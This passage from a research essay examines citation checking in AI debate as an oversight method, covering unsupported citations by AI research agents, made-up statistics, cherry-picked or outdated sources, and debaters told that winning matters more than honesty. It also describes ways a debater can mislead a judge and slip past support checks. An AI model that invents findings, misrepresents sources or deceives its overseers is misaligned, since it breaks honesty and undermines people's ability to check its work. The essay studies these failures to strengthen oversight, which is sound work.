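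Some of the apparent errors in such tests are errors in the labels. Seo and colleagues started with 1,749 examples and selected 344 in which at least one of four large models disagreed with the human label and three other model judges rated its reasoning as sound. Human reviewers decided that 117 of these labels were wrong (6.7% of the whole set) and 159 examples were ambiguous (9.1%). In the other 68 cases, the model was wrong.

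Ambiguity came most often from missing context, as when a document gives only a surname and the claim uses the full name. Other examples involved vague language, background knowledge or rounding. A reader who knows that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United will accept a claim that another reader rejects. If a document gives a figure of 1,000.3, a claim of 1,000 may be accurate or wrong depending on what the number is for.

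After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place in a ranking of models given no worked examples. This drop may be slightly unfair to MiniCheck, because the reviewers only looked at cases where a large model had disagreed with the label, so their corrections were bound to favor large models. The shares of bad labels apply to this filtered collection, not to the original benchmarks.

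Two of the best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of the clear examples but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. If two good checkers disagree about a citation in a debate, that may be a sign that the case is ambiguous, and the judge should probably read the passage.

### How far people agree

A checker's accuracy is measured by its agreement with human labels, so a very high score means little if people don't agree on the labels. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, pairs of trained annotators agreed on 88% to 92% of support judgments, depending on the task. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.69 and 0.79.

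Two experts then judged a small sample and reached a consensus on each case. Individual annotators agreed with this consensus 86% of the time for news summaries and 78% for answers in a conversation. The experts were stricter. For example, they rejected a claim about John Adams that the annotators had accepted. The relevant sentence in the source gave only the name "Adams", which left some doubt about who was meant.

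Annotators agree less when the task has more options or the cases are harder. Hirsch and colleagues asked pairs of annotators to sort 50 sentences into six categories, such as unsupported, uncited and incompletely cited. Their agreement, by a similar measure called Cohen's kappa, was 0.71. The automatic method, using GPT-5 mini, matched the final human labels on 76% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. It therefore agreed with people somewhat less than they agreed with each other, though 50 sentences is a small sample. On Seo and colleagues' 344 disputed examples, the two annotators agreed only 52.4% of the time on the first pass.

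The rate at which two people agree is only a rough upper limit on how well a checker can score. The majority view of five annotators is more reliable than any one annotator's view, so a checker could match the majority more often than a typical annotator does. But a checker that scored 99% on a benchmark with ordinary human labels would most likely have learned the annotators' habits. In a debate, some disputes about support will have no clear answer, and the judge should treat those citations as weak evidence for the claim instead of looking for a better checker.

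### Where the checks go wrong

Many errors happen because the checker hasn't read enough of the source. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from computer science papers along with the works that the papers had cited. GPT-4o accepted 16% to 17% of the correct citations when it saw only the abstract of the cited work, and 36% to 38% when it saw the full text. Every citation it accepted was correct, so all of its mistakes were rejections of correct citations.

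Choi and colleagues blame the rejections on a lack of specialist knowledge and oversensitivity to small differences in terminology. Some of the rejections may have been fair, because researchers often cite a paper for a method or a dataset, and such a paper doesn't have to prove the sentence that cites it. CiteGuard, the system Choi and colleagues built, can search inside papers. With DeepSeek-R1, it found the missing reference for 68.1% of passages, compared with 69.2% for people. But finding a suitable reference is a different task from judging whether a source supports a claim, so this doesn't show that CiteGuard would judge support well.

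When an article is behind a paywall, a checker can often read only the abstract. The checker should then report that the abstract doesn't settle the claim and leave the support check open.

Debaters have the same problem when they write from search results. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model write reports from retrieved sources. When the model saw 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, the share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 45% to 58%, as scored by an automatic checker. A second, independent checker also found an increase. A debater may therefore cite a source badly without intending to mislead, because it read only the first paragraph.

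Checkers also miss evidence that is spread across a document. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the claim is that experts reject the airlines' excuse that weather and labor problems are both beyond their control. The source is an interview about delayed flights, in which the expert says, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." The expert accepts the excuse for weather but not for labor, but a checker can see this only by connecting the remark with what the interviewer said earlier.

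Checking some claims also requires arithmetic, such as when a claim gives the total running time of three films and the source gives the length of each. Chaganti's main checker compares a claim with one window of text at a time and keeps the highest score. This is quick, but it can't add up numbers from different windows, and it will miss a qualification that appears in another window.

A dropped hedge or limit is harder to notice because the claim and the source use nearly the same words. A debater might turn "may reduce" into "reduces", or describe a result in adults over 65 as true of people in general. Under the strict rule about missing context, such claims don't have full support. A checker could list the limits stated in the passage (who was studied, where, for how long and how certain the result is) and look for each one in the claim.

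Hirsch and colleagues test for quotations that have lost their context by asking whether the whole document supports the extracted passage. In two AI research systems, 3.8% and 6.4% of the extracts failed this test. It would also catch the clipped quotation "the zone reduced asthma admissions", even though a string search finds those words in the source.

### When a trusted model rewrites the arguments

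A confident tone may sway a judge. To prevent this, whoever runs the debate could have a trusted model (one they are confident won't try to mislead them) rewrite both sides' arguments in a neutral style before the judge reads them. However, the rewriting can introduce errors in the citations.

Suppose the debater writes, "The study suggests that the zone may have contributed to a 30% fall in nitrogen dioxide at roadside monitors." The trusted model shortens this to "The zone cut nitrogen dioxide by 30%." The number and the reference are unchanged, but the claim is now much stronger because it omits the doubt about the cause and the fact that the monitors were beside roads. Even if the study supports the first version, it doesn't support the second.

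The quotation check has to come before the rewriting. If the trusted model changes "reduction" to "drop" inside a quotation, a later string search will flag an honest debater. The model could also correct a misquotation and hide the debater's mistake. A program can avoid both problems by checking the original text first and then replacing every quotation, number and reference with a code. The trusted model rewrites the words around the codes. The program then confirms that each code appears exactly once and puts the original items back.

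These codes don't prevent changes in meaning. If the original gives a 30% fall in nitrogen dioxide and a 3.5% fall in traffic, the trusted model could swap the two codes, and both would still be present. The support check therefore has to cover the wording the judge will read. Otherwise the judge may see a mark of approval beside a claim no checker has tested.

Running the support check on the original sentence as well doubles the number of checks, but it is worth doing because it shows whether the debater or the trusted model made the mistake. If the original passes and the new version fails, the trusted model introduced the error, and the judge should see the original instead. If both fail, the debater is at fault. If the original fails and the new version passes, the trusted model has toned down an exaggeration. The judge can then rely on the new version, but the debater's training should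 still count the exaggeration as an error.

None of the four debate experiments that checked quotations compared checking them before rewriting with checking them afterward. The nearest evidence comes from Hirsch and colleagues, who studied research systems in which several models pass text to one another. In two of the systems, components that summarized a single document made mistakes in 0.9% and 14.9% of sentences. In a third, a component that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0%. This comparison is rough because the systems used different models and the mistakes include lost citations as well as unsupported statements.

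Rewriting one debater's argument is more like summarizing a single document, so it would probably leave most claims intact. Having the trusted model merge both sides' arguments into one text would be riskier. Hirsch and colleagues also improved citation recall by 5% with two changes, one of which was to pass on raw excerpts from the sources instead of a model's notes. A debate could similarly show the judge the unaltered source passage beside each rewritten claim.

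## How often do real sources fail to support the claims attached to them?

Models with web search seldom invent sources, but they often cite real ones that don't support their claims. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 such models and found that most gave links that nearly always worked. However, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 24% to 77%. Medical articles also misreport their sources in about one case in six. These rates are hard to compare because studies define support differently, and the same answers can score 37% under one definition and 98% under another.

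### Working links and unsupported claims

In the test, each model searched the web and wrote reports on questions from two benchmarks for research agents. A program matched every sentence with its links and fetched the pages. A language model then graded whether each page was about the same subject as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence.

| Model | Link works | Page on subject | Page supports claim |
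|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
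| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Fewer than half of the pages GPT-5.4 cited supported the claims, but a judge who opened the links and skimmed the pages would find almost nothing wrong. Newer models weren't reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5.4.

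Small differences in the table mean little, because each model was probably tested on only 30 of the 130 questions the paper describes. The share of questions for which a model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth. Pixtral Large produced one for 17% of its questions, which would be five reports.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make while researching. The share of supported claims fell as the limit rose.

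| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The shares of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers' explanation is information overload, meaning that a model that has read many pages is more likely to mix up which page said what. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it against other explanations. For example, a model that has read only two pages may also make fewer and simpler claims.

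The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage. The figures for two calls could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude Opus 4.6, so both starting points are uncertain. GPT-5.4's fall from 46% to 17% between 10 and 150 calls is probably real, because each of those percentages implies about a hundred citations or more. A debater with a larger research budget may therefore produce a worse-supported argument, at least with models of that generation.

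Several of the grading rules lower the scores. A citation fails if its page contradicts the claim, doesn't address it, or leaves it uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage has to support all the uncited sentences before it, even those it wasn't intended to cover. The program also grades each link separately, so two pages that support a sentence only in combination both fail.

The relevance grader saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page. The researchers don't say whether the support grader had the same limit. If it did, any fact past that point would have counted as missing. They calibrated the support grader by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments, but they don't report how often it was wrong. The share of citations that would mislead a reader is probably lower than the failure rates, though it is hard to say by how much.

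### Lost citations and invented facts

A claim can also fail the check because the model lost track of a good source. Hirsch and colleagues looked for such cases in three open-source research systems. In these systems, some models search and take notes, and another, the orchestrator, assembles the report. For each faulty sentence, they first tested whether the orchestrator's inputs supported it. If the inputs supported it and the citations matched, they repeated the test on the model that had supplied those inputs, and so on back to the web pages.

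Of the sentences that needed a citation, 58.7% had adequate support in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. A sentence with no citation counted as a failure, whereas Onweller's team graded only sentences that had one. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and all of them in TrajectoryKit's.

The three systems failed in different ways. Statements that went beyond a model's inputs made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q, 11% in MS-Agent and 95% in TrajectoryKit. Multiplying these shares by the failure rates suggests that roughly 13%, 8% and 88% of their sentences, respectively, contained something made up. So MS-Agent's citation score was half of AI-Q's, but a smaller share of its sentences probably contained made-up material. Some of its citations pointed to the system's internal notes instead of the source. TrajectoryKit,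 which ran on a much smaller model, repeatedly attached precise, made-up statistics to sources that didn't contain them.

A judge who saw only the overall scores would trust MS-Agent far less than AI-Q, even though many of MS-Agent's faults could be fixed just by correcting a reference. In a second test, on 50 questions, AI-Q supported 64.5% of the sentences that needed a citation. Its citation precision, which considers only the citations it gave, was 87.6%. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised these figures to 69.6% and 91.0%.

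### The same answers under different definitions

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a more generous rule. Its program for checking medical answers, SourceCheckup, counts a statement as supported if any source in the answer supports it, because it was hard to tell which source a model meant for which statement. The program's grader, GPT-4, agreed with the majority of three doctors in 88% of cases.

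The published study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers seven models and 800 questions. About 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Scoring whole answers gives a harsher result than scoring statements. If an answer makes five statements and each independently has a 90% chance of being supported, the chance that all five are supported is 59%.

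More recent work shows that the results depend heavily on how much text the grader sees. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked them to answer questions and back every claim with a verbatim quotation. The grader saw the question, the claim and the quotation, but not the rest of the guideline. The researchers then searched the same sections for better quotations to support the failed claims. The table gives the results for five of the models, as shares of all their claims.

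| Model | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In most of Claude Opus 5's failures, therefore, the guideline did support the claim, but the quotation was too short to show it. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often gave no quotation or got the wording wrong. GPT-5 mini had the best score for full support here, but one of the worst when it had to find its own sources on the web. A support rate describes a model doing a particular task under a particular rule, and may not carry over to a debate.

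Which source is checked matters just as much in ordinary use. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with further tests run through the companies' APIs. The citation directly after a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time. Many of the other claims were supported by another page cited in the same answer, or by a search result the model never cited. At least 15% had no support in any of these pages, and these claims tended to be less accurate. Only 1% to 2% of the cited links were invented.

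Few of these studies report how often a source contradicts the claim, but *MagTrace* (2026), a study of AI systems that collect findings on the magnetic properties of materials, does. When the systems searched the literature, the abstract of the cited paper contradicted the claim in 5% to 7% of cases. For a model working from memory, the rate was 17%, though from only 122 citations. Citations found by searching failed more often because the abstract didn't address the claim than because it contradicted it.

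Citations of real papers partly support the claim much more often than they point to the wrong paper. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three open models on biomedical research questions and graded 4,649 such citations. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. The share of wrong papers was 10.6% with a second grading model, so the choice of grader alone can change this rate by a third.

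Late-2026 models still overstate what their sources establish. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models including GPT-6 Astra whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions, taken from newly accepted papers that the models could not find in their searches. In 43 cases, a model described an earlier paper as answering the question fully or in all but one important respect. Independent checks found that 34 of those descriptions were wrong. The sample is small and covers one demanding kind of claim, so this isn't a general failure rate.

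The models usually caught the mistakes when asked to check the papers again separately, rejecting 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. In a related test, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong descriptions and kept 230 of 245 correct ones, so they weren't simply rejecting everything. A debater that reread each source before submitting its argument could presumably remove many of these errors.

### How often people misreport their sources

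Medical researchers have studied this problem in their own journals since the 1980s. They call it quotation error, where "quotation" means any claim attributed to a source, including a paraphrase. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked 32,074 such claims.

They estimate that 16.9% of the claims misreported the source in some way. Major errors, where the source doesn't bear out the claim at all, accounted for 8.0%, and minor errors, such as a slightly wrong number of patients, for 7.8%. (These don't add up exactly, because not every study reported both.)

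The total also includes some secondary quotations, where an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another paper. The claim may well be true, but a reader has to follow a second reference to check it.

The error rate hasn't improved in 40 years. It varies widely, and a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Articles in prestigious journals did only slightly better. Baethge and Jergas point out that many errors have innocent causes, such as misreading a source or revising a sentence without updating its reference. In an earlier study by Baethge, 21% of the misreported claims were highly important to the article's message and only 5% were negligible.

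Earlier estimates disagree partly because researchers counted differently. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put the total error rate at 25.4%. Many of the underlying studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, but an article cites each reference about 1.6 times on average. When Jergas and Baethge recalculated the rate from the same studies, dividing by an estimated number of claims instead, it fell to 17.0%. Mogull made a similar correction, left out secondary quotations where possible, and arrived at 14.5%, with about two thirds of the errors major.

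None of these studies graded people and models by the same rule. The closest comparison is probably between major errors in medical articles (8%) and wrong papers in the biomedical answers (11% to 16%). On that comparison, the models did worse than people, but by much less than a full-support rate of 37% suggests.

### What a strict rule would do to honest debaters

Suppose a debater forfeits if any of its citations fails the support check. An honest debater that cites ten sources as carefully as the average medical author has a 57% chance of making at least one major error. If minor errors and secondary quotations also count, the chance is 84%. Both figures assume that errors are independent and that the checker is perfect, but a real checker would also wrongly flag some sound citations.

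The rule would also be a poor way to tell the debaters apart. If the dishonest debater makes major errors twice as often (16%) and also cites ten sources, the possible outcomes are:

| Who has at least one major error | Chance |
|---|---|
| Only the dishonest debater | 36% |
| Only the honest debater | 10% |
| Both | 47% |
| Neither | 8% |

The rule picks the right answer in barely a third of debates. In most of the others, it doesn't pick either answer, because both debaters forfeit or neither does.

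Debaters could also satisfy a strict rule by making easier claims. Chaganti's small model gave a hint of this. When it saw only 400 characters of each source, it supported 45% of its cited claims when it used papers from its own search, but only 37% when it used papers that experts had cited. Chaganti attributes this to the better papers leading the model to make harder claims. A debater under threat of forfeit might therefore choose a safe claim from a convenient source over a more useful claim from a better one.

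The consequence should depend on how the citation failed. If the source supports only part of the claim, the judge can accept that part. If the quotation is too short, the debater can supply a longer one, which would have been enough to support most of Claude Opus 5's failed claims. A source that doesn't address the claim should add no weight. A source that contradicts the claim counts for the other side, and a penalty seems fair if the debater has seen the passage and still repeats the claim.

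## Can the opposing debater catch what the checks miss?

An opposing debater can sometimes do this by bringing in evidence that checking a single claim and its citation wouldn't turn up, such as a contrary study or a passage the other side left out. In an experiment on disputed claims about COVID-19, judges gave the right answer after 70.1% of debates and 60.0% of consultancies. The experiment didn't measure how much the citations contributed to this difference, and the researchers describe no check of the evidence the debaters cited.

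### Accurate citations that mislead

A debater can cite one favorable study and ignore the rest. Suppose low-emission zones have no effect on asthma, and researchers have run 20 independent studies, each with a 5% chance of finding a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one study finds a benefit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A debater who finds such a study can describe it accurately, and the citation will pass the existence, quotation and support checks.

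*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which an automated fact-checker relied on an outdated source. The checker rejected the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population now lives in urban areas because one source put the share at 36% in 2008, although its search had also found a newer source that gave 52%. The older figure may be accurate for 2008, so a debater could quote it correctly and still mislead a judge who hadn't seen the newer one.

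Weak sources can pass the checks too. In a consultancy transcript from Rahman and colleagues, the consultant had to defend the false claim that nobody had shown that air conditioning carries droplets containing the coronavirus. It cited a blog post about home heating and cooling for the claim that studies had found the virus's genetic material in ventilation systems but had linked no infections to it. Even if the post says that, it is a poor source on infection research. When the judge asked a good question, whether air conditioners recirculate air that may contain the virus, the consultant repeated the claim from the blog. The judge went from 75% confidence in the right answer to 100% confidence in the wrong one.

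A retracted paper can also pass all three checks. A program can catch many retractions by looking up each paper in a list of retracted work, but no such list exists for weak blog posts.

A third problem is that the document may qualify the cited finding elsewhere. The study of the low-emission zone might report a 30% fall in nitrogen dioxide on page 4 and mention in an appendix that half of the monitors were moved to quieter streets midway through. A checker that reads only the passages most similar to the claim could easily miss the appendix.

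Finally, several sources may all rest on the same study. A newspaper, a council report and a think tank might all have taken the 30% figure from it. Suppose a judge starts at even odds, and each independent study triples the odds in favor of the claim. Three independent studies would raise the odds to 27 to 1, or 96% confidence. If all three sources repeat one study, the odds should be only 3 to 1, or 75%.

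### What an opponent could add

Debate is meant to catch these omissions because the opponent wins by exposing them. Michael and colleagues expect opposing debaters to become more useful as models get better at arguing convincingly for wrong answers. How the opponent should reply depends on what is wrong with the citation.

| Misleading citation | A good reply | What the opponent needs |
|---|---|---|
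| One favorable study among many | The contrary studies, or a review that combines them all | Its own search tool |
| A weak or retracted source | The retraction notice, or a better source | Some knowledge of the field |
| A passage qualified elsewhere | The missing qualification | The full text of the source |
| Several sources resting on one | The footnotes that lead back to the same study | The full text of every source |

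Even a good reply can leave the judge with a false picture of the evidence as a whole. If 19 studies found no benefit and one did, each debater may cite one study, and the judge will see an even split. Rahman and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they collected sources for their debaters. Reliable sources were plentiful, but finding sources for the false side often took targeted searches of unreliable websites. The debate format still gave both sides the same number of turns. Rather than answer an unrepresentative study with another single study, an opponent would do better to cite a systematic review, which reports how its authors searched and what they found.

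### The COVID-19 debates

Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the human judges could ask questions after each round. Half of the 68 people recruited as judges held mainstream views about COVID-19, and the other half were skeptical of vaccines and masks and thought the virus was man-made.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
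|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 448 | 448 |
| Right answer beforehand | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Right answer afterward | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Right answer afterward, mainstream judges | 71.1% | 55.9% |
| Right answer afterward, skeptical judges | 69.0% | 64.3% |
| Mainstream judges who went from right to wrong | 8.6% | 22.9% |

The difference between debate and consultancy among skeptical judges was not statistically significant.

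The consultancy average combines sessions where the consultant argued for the right answer, in which judges were right 84% of the time, with sessions where it argued for the wrong one, in which they were right only 37% of the time (recalculated from the paper's breakdown). An opponent therefore seems to protect judges from a misleading expert, but to make them somewhat less accurate when the expert is right. The value of this protection depends on how often the expert would be wrong, which was about half the time in this experiment.

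Part of the advantage may also have come from the choice of judges. The 51 people who judged debates had all judged consultancies first, and the researchers had selected them for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. They were more practiced and perhaps more careful than the consultancy group. They were only slightly more accurate before the debates, so they probably didn't know much more about the subject.

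We can learn even less about citations from the experiment, because the experts had sources to cite in both protocols and the researchers ran no version without them. For each claim, the researchers collected search results from both reliable and unreliable sites, then had GPT-4o expand the short search extracts to give the debaters enough to cite. A debater could therefore have reported its material faithfully and still attributed to a web page something that GPT-4o had added. The researchers say they took care to keep these expansions accurate, but their appendices describe no step in which a person or a program compared the debaters' statements with the original pages. The human judges had no access to the sources.

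The study also used model judges, some of which played a person with particular beliefs. The instructions for those judges counted evidence as "verified" if it came with a web address, so an invented finding with a link would have qualified. The debaters' instructions mentioned deductions for misrepresenting evidence, but also said that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

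The debaters mostly answered evidence with other evidence. Rahman and colleagues had two models look for persuasion strategies in the arguments. Both models found debaters presenting conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the debates, but pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% to 8%.

Two of the published transcripts show how much the judge's decision depends on the opponent's reply. In one, the claim was that most people who recover from COVID-19 make antibodies, which is true. The debater arguing against it cited a study in which some patients had undetectable antibody levels. The opponent replied that 94% of patients in the same study had higher levels than uninfected people, and the judge switched to the right answer. This was easy to catch because the debater who cited the study had also mentioned the 94% figure, so the opponent didn't have to open the source.

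The claim in the other transcript was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure. The debater in favor cited a finding that 43% of male plasma donors had enough antibodies for a trial, compared with 29% of female donors. The opponent accepted this and argued that women's antibodies last longer. The judge switched from "false" to "true", partly because of this concession. The opponent would have done better to ask whether plasma donors are typical of everyone exposed to the virus. The dataset labels the claim false, but "true" was a reasonable verdict given what the judge had read.

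Asking the debater for more detail is a poor substitute for an opponent. In a consultancy with a model judge, the judge asked whether the cited studies had allowed for cultural differences, regional differences in public health messaging and differences in how men and women saw the risk. The consultant said they had allowed for all three. These answers may be true, but they also need to be checked.

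### Judges who do their own research

The judge could instead look for the missing evidence. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this without an opposing debater. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants read an answer by GPT-4 and could then check its claims online. Half of them also received research questions, written by the same model, meant to help them work out whether the answer was right.

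The judges thus checked sources themselves as part of the design. The research questions gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers point to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. An opponent might reduce this bias by giving the judge something specific to look for on the other side, but the experiment didn't test that.

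An earlier experiment by the same team included a very short form of debate, without online research or source checking. GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. People who could talk to it scored 69%, and people who also saw one argument for each answer scored 73%, not significantly different from the model alone. Each side made only one argument, so neither could respond to the other. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Recchia, examine a less restricted format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

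### Fact-checking systems built on debate

Some automated fact-checkers use debate to weigh the evidence they retrieve. One is DebateCV, which He and colleagues built after studying errors like the one about Nigeria. One model supports a claim and another disputes it, and both have the same evidence. A third model, the moderator, summarizes each round and gives the verdict.

The researchers tested DebateCV on 500 claims from fact-checking organizations. It improved accuracy over earlier methods by 3.0% with the evidence human fact-checkers used, and by 1.8% with automatically retrieved evidence. These gains include the effect of training the moderator, which had struggled with complex claims even when the debaters argued well. DebateCV was not designed to check sources. The debaters can dispute how to read the evidence, but they can't cite a contrary study that isn't in the evidence set.

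The test's possible verdicts usefully include "Conflicting Evidence/Cherry-picking". A judge who has to choose between two answers cannot record that a statement is accurate but relies on cherry-picked evidence.

In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), two debaters search for evidence throughout the debate, one in a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other on the live web. After each round, each debater can change its searches in response to what the other said. The debaters have no assigned sides and are instructed to reach a consensus. Accuracy was up to 5.5% higher than with an earlier system that collected all its evidence before the debate began.

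Tool-MAD does include a support check. After each round, a model splits each debater's answer into statements and calculates

faithfulness = statements supported by the retrieved documents / all statements.

If the score falls below 0.7, the debate continues. An answer with eight supported statements out of ten would therefore pass, no matter which two were unsupported. The score also doesn't measure the quality of the documents. The debate can end when the debaters agree, so two debaters who had each found a copy of the same mistaken report could end it early with the wrong answer.

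### When an opponent helps

To expose an omission, the opponent needs to be able to read the sources the other debater cited. Tool-MAD's separate search tools may turn up a wider range of evidence, but a debater that can search only Wikipedia can't read the appendix of a paywalled study. Whoever runs the debate should give each side the full text of every document the other side cites, and a way to search for more.

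The opponent also has to be skilled enough to find the problem. In Khan and colleagues' story debates, the honest debater often chose its evidence poorly, even though it had the whole text. Finding a contrary study among thousands of papers is harder than finding evidence in one story. Michael and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on questions that draw on large bodies of scientific knowledge, which their experiment didn't test. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a study of debates about code and logic, recommends testing beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

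The opponent then needs a turn to reply. In the debate about whether recovered patients make antibodies, the second debater cited a new study in the final message, when the first had no turn left. Banning new evidence from closing rebuttals, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) did, would prevent this. One reply may be enough, since in the code and logic debates most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and removing the rebuttal rounds changed little. But a dispute over a source may need more, because the first debater could have a good answer to the criticism.

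Finally, the judge has to tell a sound rebuttal from a confident one. Liu and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about detective stories in which both sides worked from the same facts and could not invent any. Presenting one side's case more manipulatively moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only changes in presentation that swayed at least one of six model judges, so ordinary differences in style may matter less.

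Debate does not reliably make model judges more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, it raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, on questions where about half of them had started with a mistaken general belief. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

An opponent can fail at any of these points. Suppose, for illustration, that it has access to the relevant document 80% of the time, finds the problem in 80% of those cases, and has room to explain it in 80% of those. If the judge then accepts a sound explanation 80% of the time, the debate corrects only about 41% of misleading citations.

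The same numbers limit what a judge can infer from an opponent's silence. This opponent would raise a real problem 51% of the time. If the judge initially sees a 50% chance that a citation hides a serious omission, the opponent's silence lowers it only to 33%.

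## Who should check a citation, and who should pay?

The debater who cites a source should normally have to show where it supports the claim, because no other participant can do that as easily. Someone else then has to check at least some of those passages. The opponent has a reason to check, but less of one as bad citations become rare, so a debate also needs some random checks. None of the debate experiments described so far compared ways of dividing this work, so the case for any of them rests largely on arithmetic. The payoffs used below are illustrative.

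A reference is about 30 words long. A 30-page paper with 400 words per page has 12,000 words, which take an hour to read at 200 words a minute. AI debaters read much faster, but an opponent checking the citation still has to process 400 times as much text as the citing debater wrote. It then has to explain what it found to a judge who hasn't read the paper.

Checking a citation takes much less time if the citing debater also gives the page and the passage. Suppose a debater cites ten papers without page numbers, and a human opponent has to read for three hours to check three of them. If the debater instead spends one minute per paper adding the passage, and the opponent spends five minutes checking each of the three in context, the two sides together spend 25 minutes. The opponent still needs access to the whole of each paper.

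### Four ways to divide the work

| Who checks | Cost | Incentive | Likely failure | Effect on honest debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing debater, in advance | A little work on every citation, even undisputed ones | Wants the citation to count | Picks a flattering passage or makes up the document | Small and steady, but larger for books and paywalled papers |
| Opponent, by challenge | A lot of work on a few citations | Wins by exposing a bad citation, and perhaps by attacking a good one | Stops looking when bad citations are rare | They have to answer unfounded challenges |
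| Judge, by audit | Takes the judge's own time, which is the scarcest | Wants the right answer, whichever side it favors | Checks too little or misreads a technical source | Light, but depends on which citation the judge picks |
| Neutral tool, on everything | Low for existence and quotations, higher for support | None, so its effort doesn't vary | Makes the same errors every time, and debaters learn them | More false flags, because it checks every sound citation |

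Advance proof has some support from philosophy. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) argues that everyone in a reasoned discussion generally owes reasons for their own claims. On this view, placing the burden on one side alone is an exception found mainly in law and formal debate, which don't aim directly at truth. Because AI debate aims at truth, both debaters should document what they cite.

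Having the opponent challenge citations is closest to the original idea of debate. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes a protocol in which each debater objects to parts of the other's argument, and the other debater concedes or contests each objection. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. If the opponent can't show a flaw in an argument, the judge assumes the argument is correct. For citations, that rule would leave all the checking to the opponent, including the hour of reading.

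The rule fails when the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments about physics problems, and say they had no fix. Michael and colleagues saw little of this problem in their debates about short stories. A debater could create much the same problem by citing a 900-page report without a page number.

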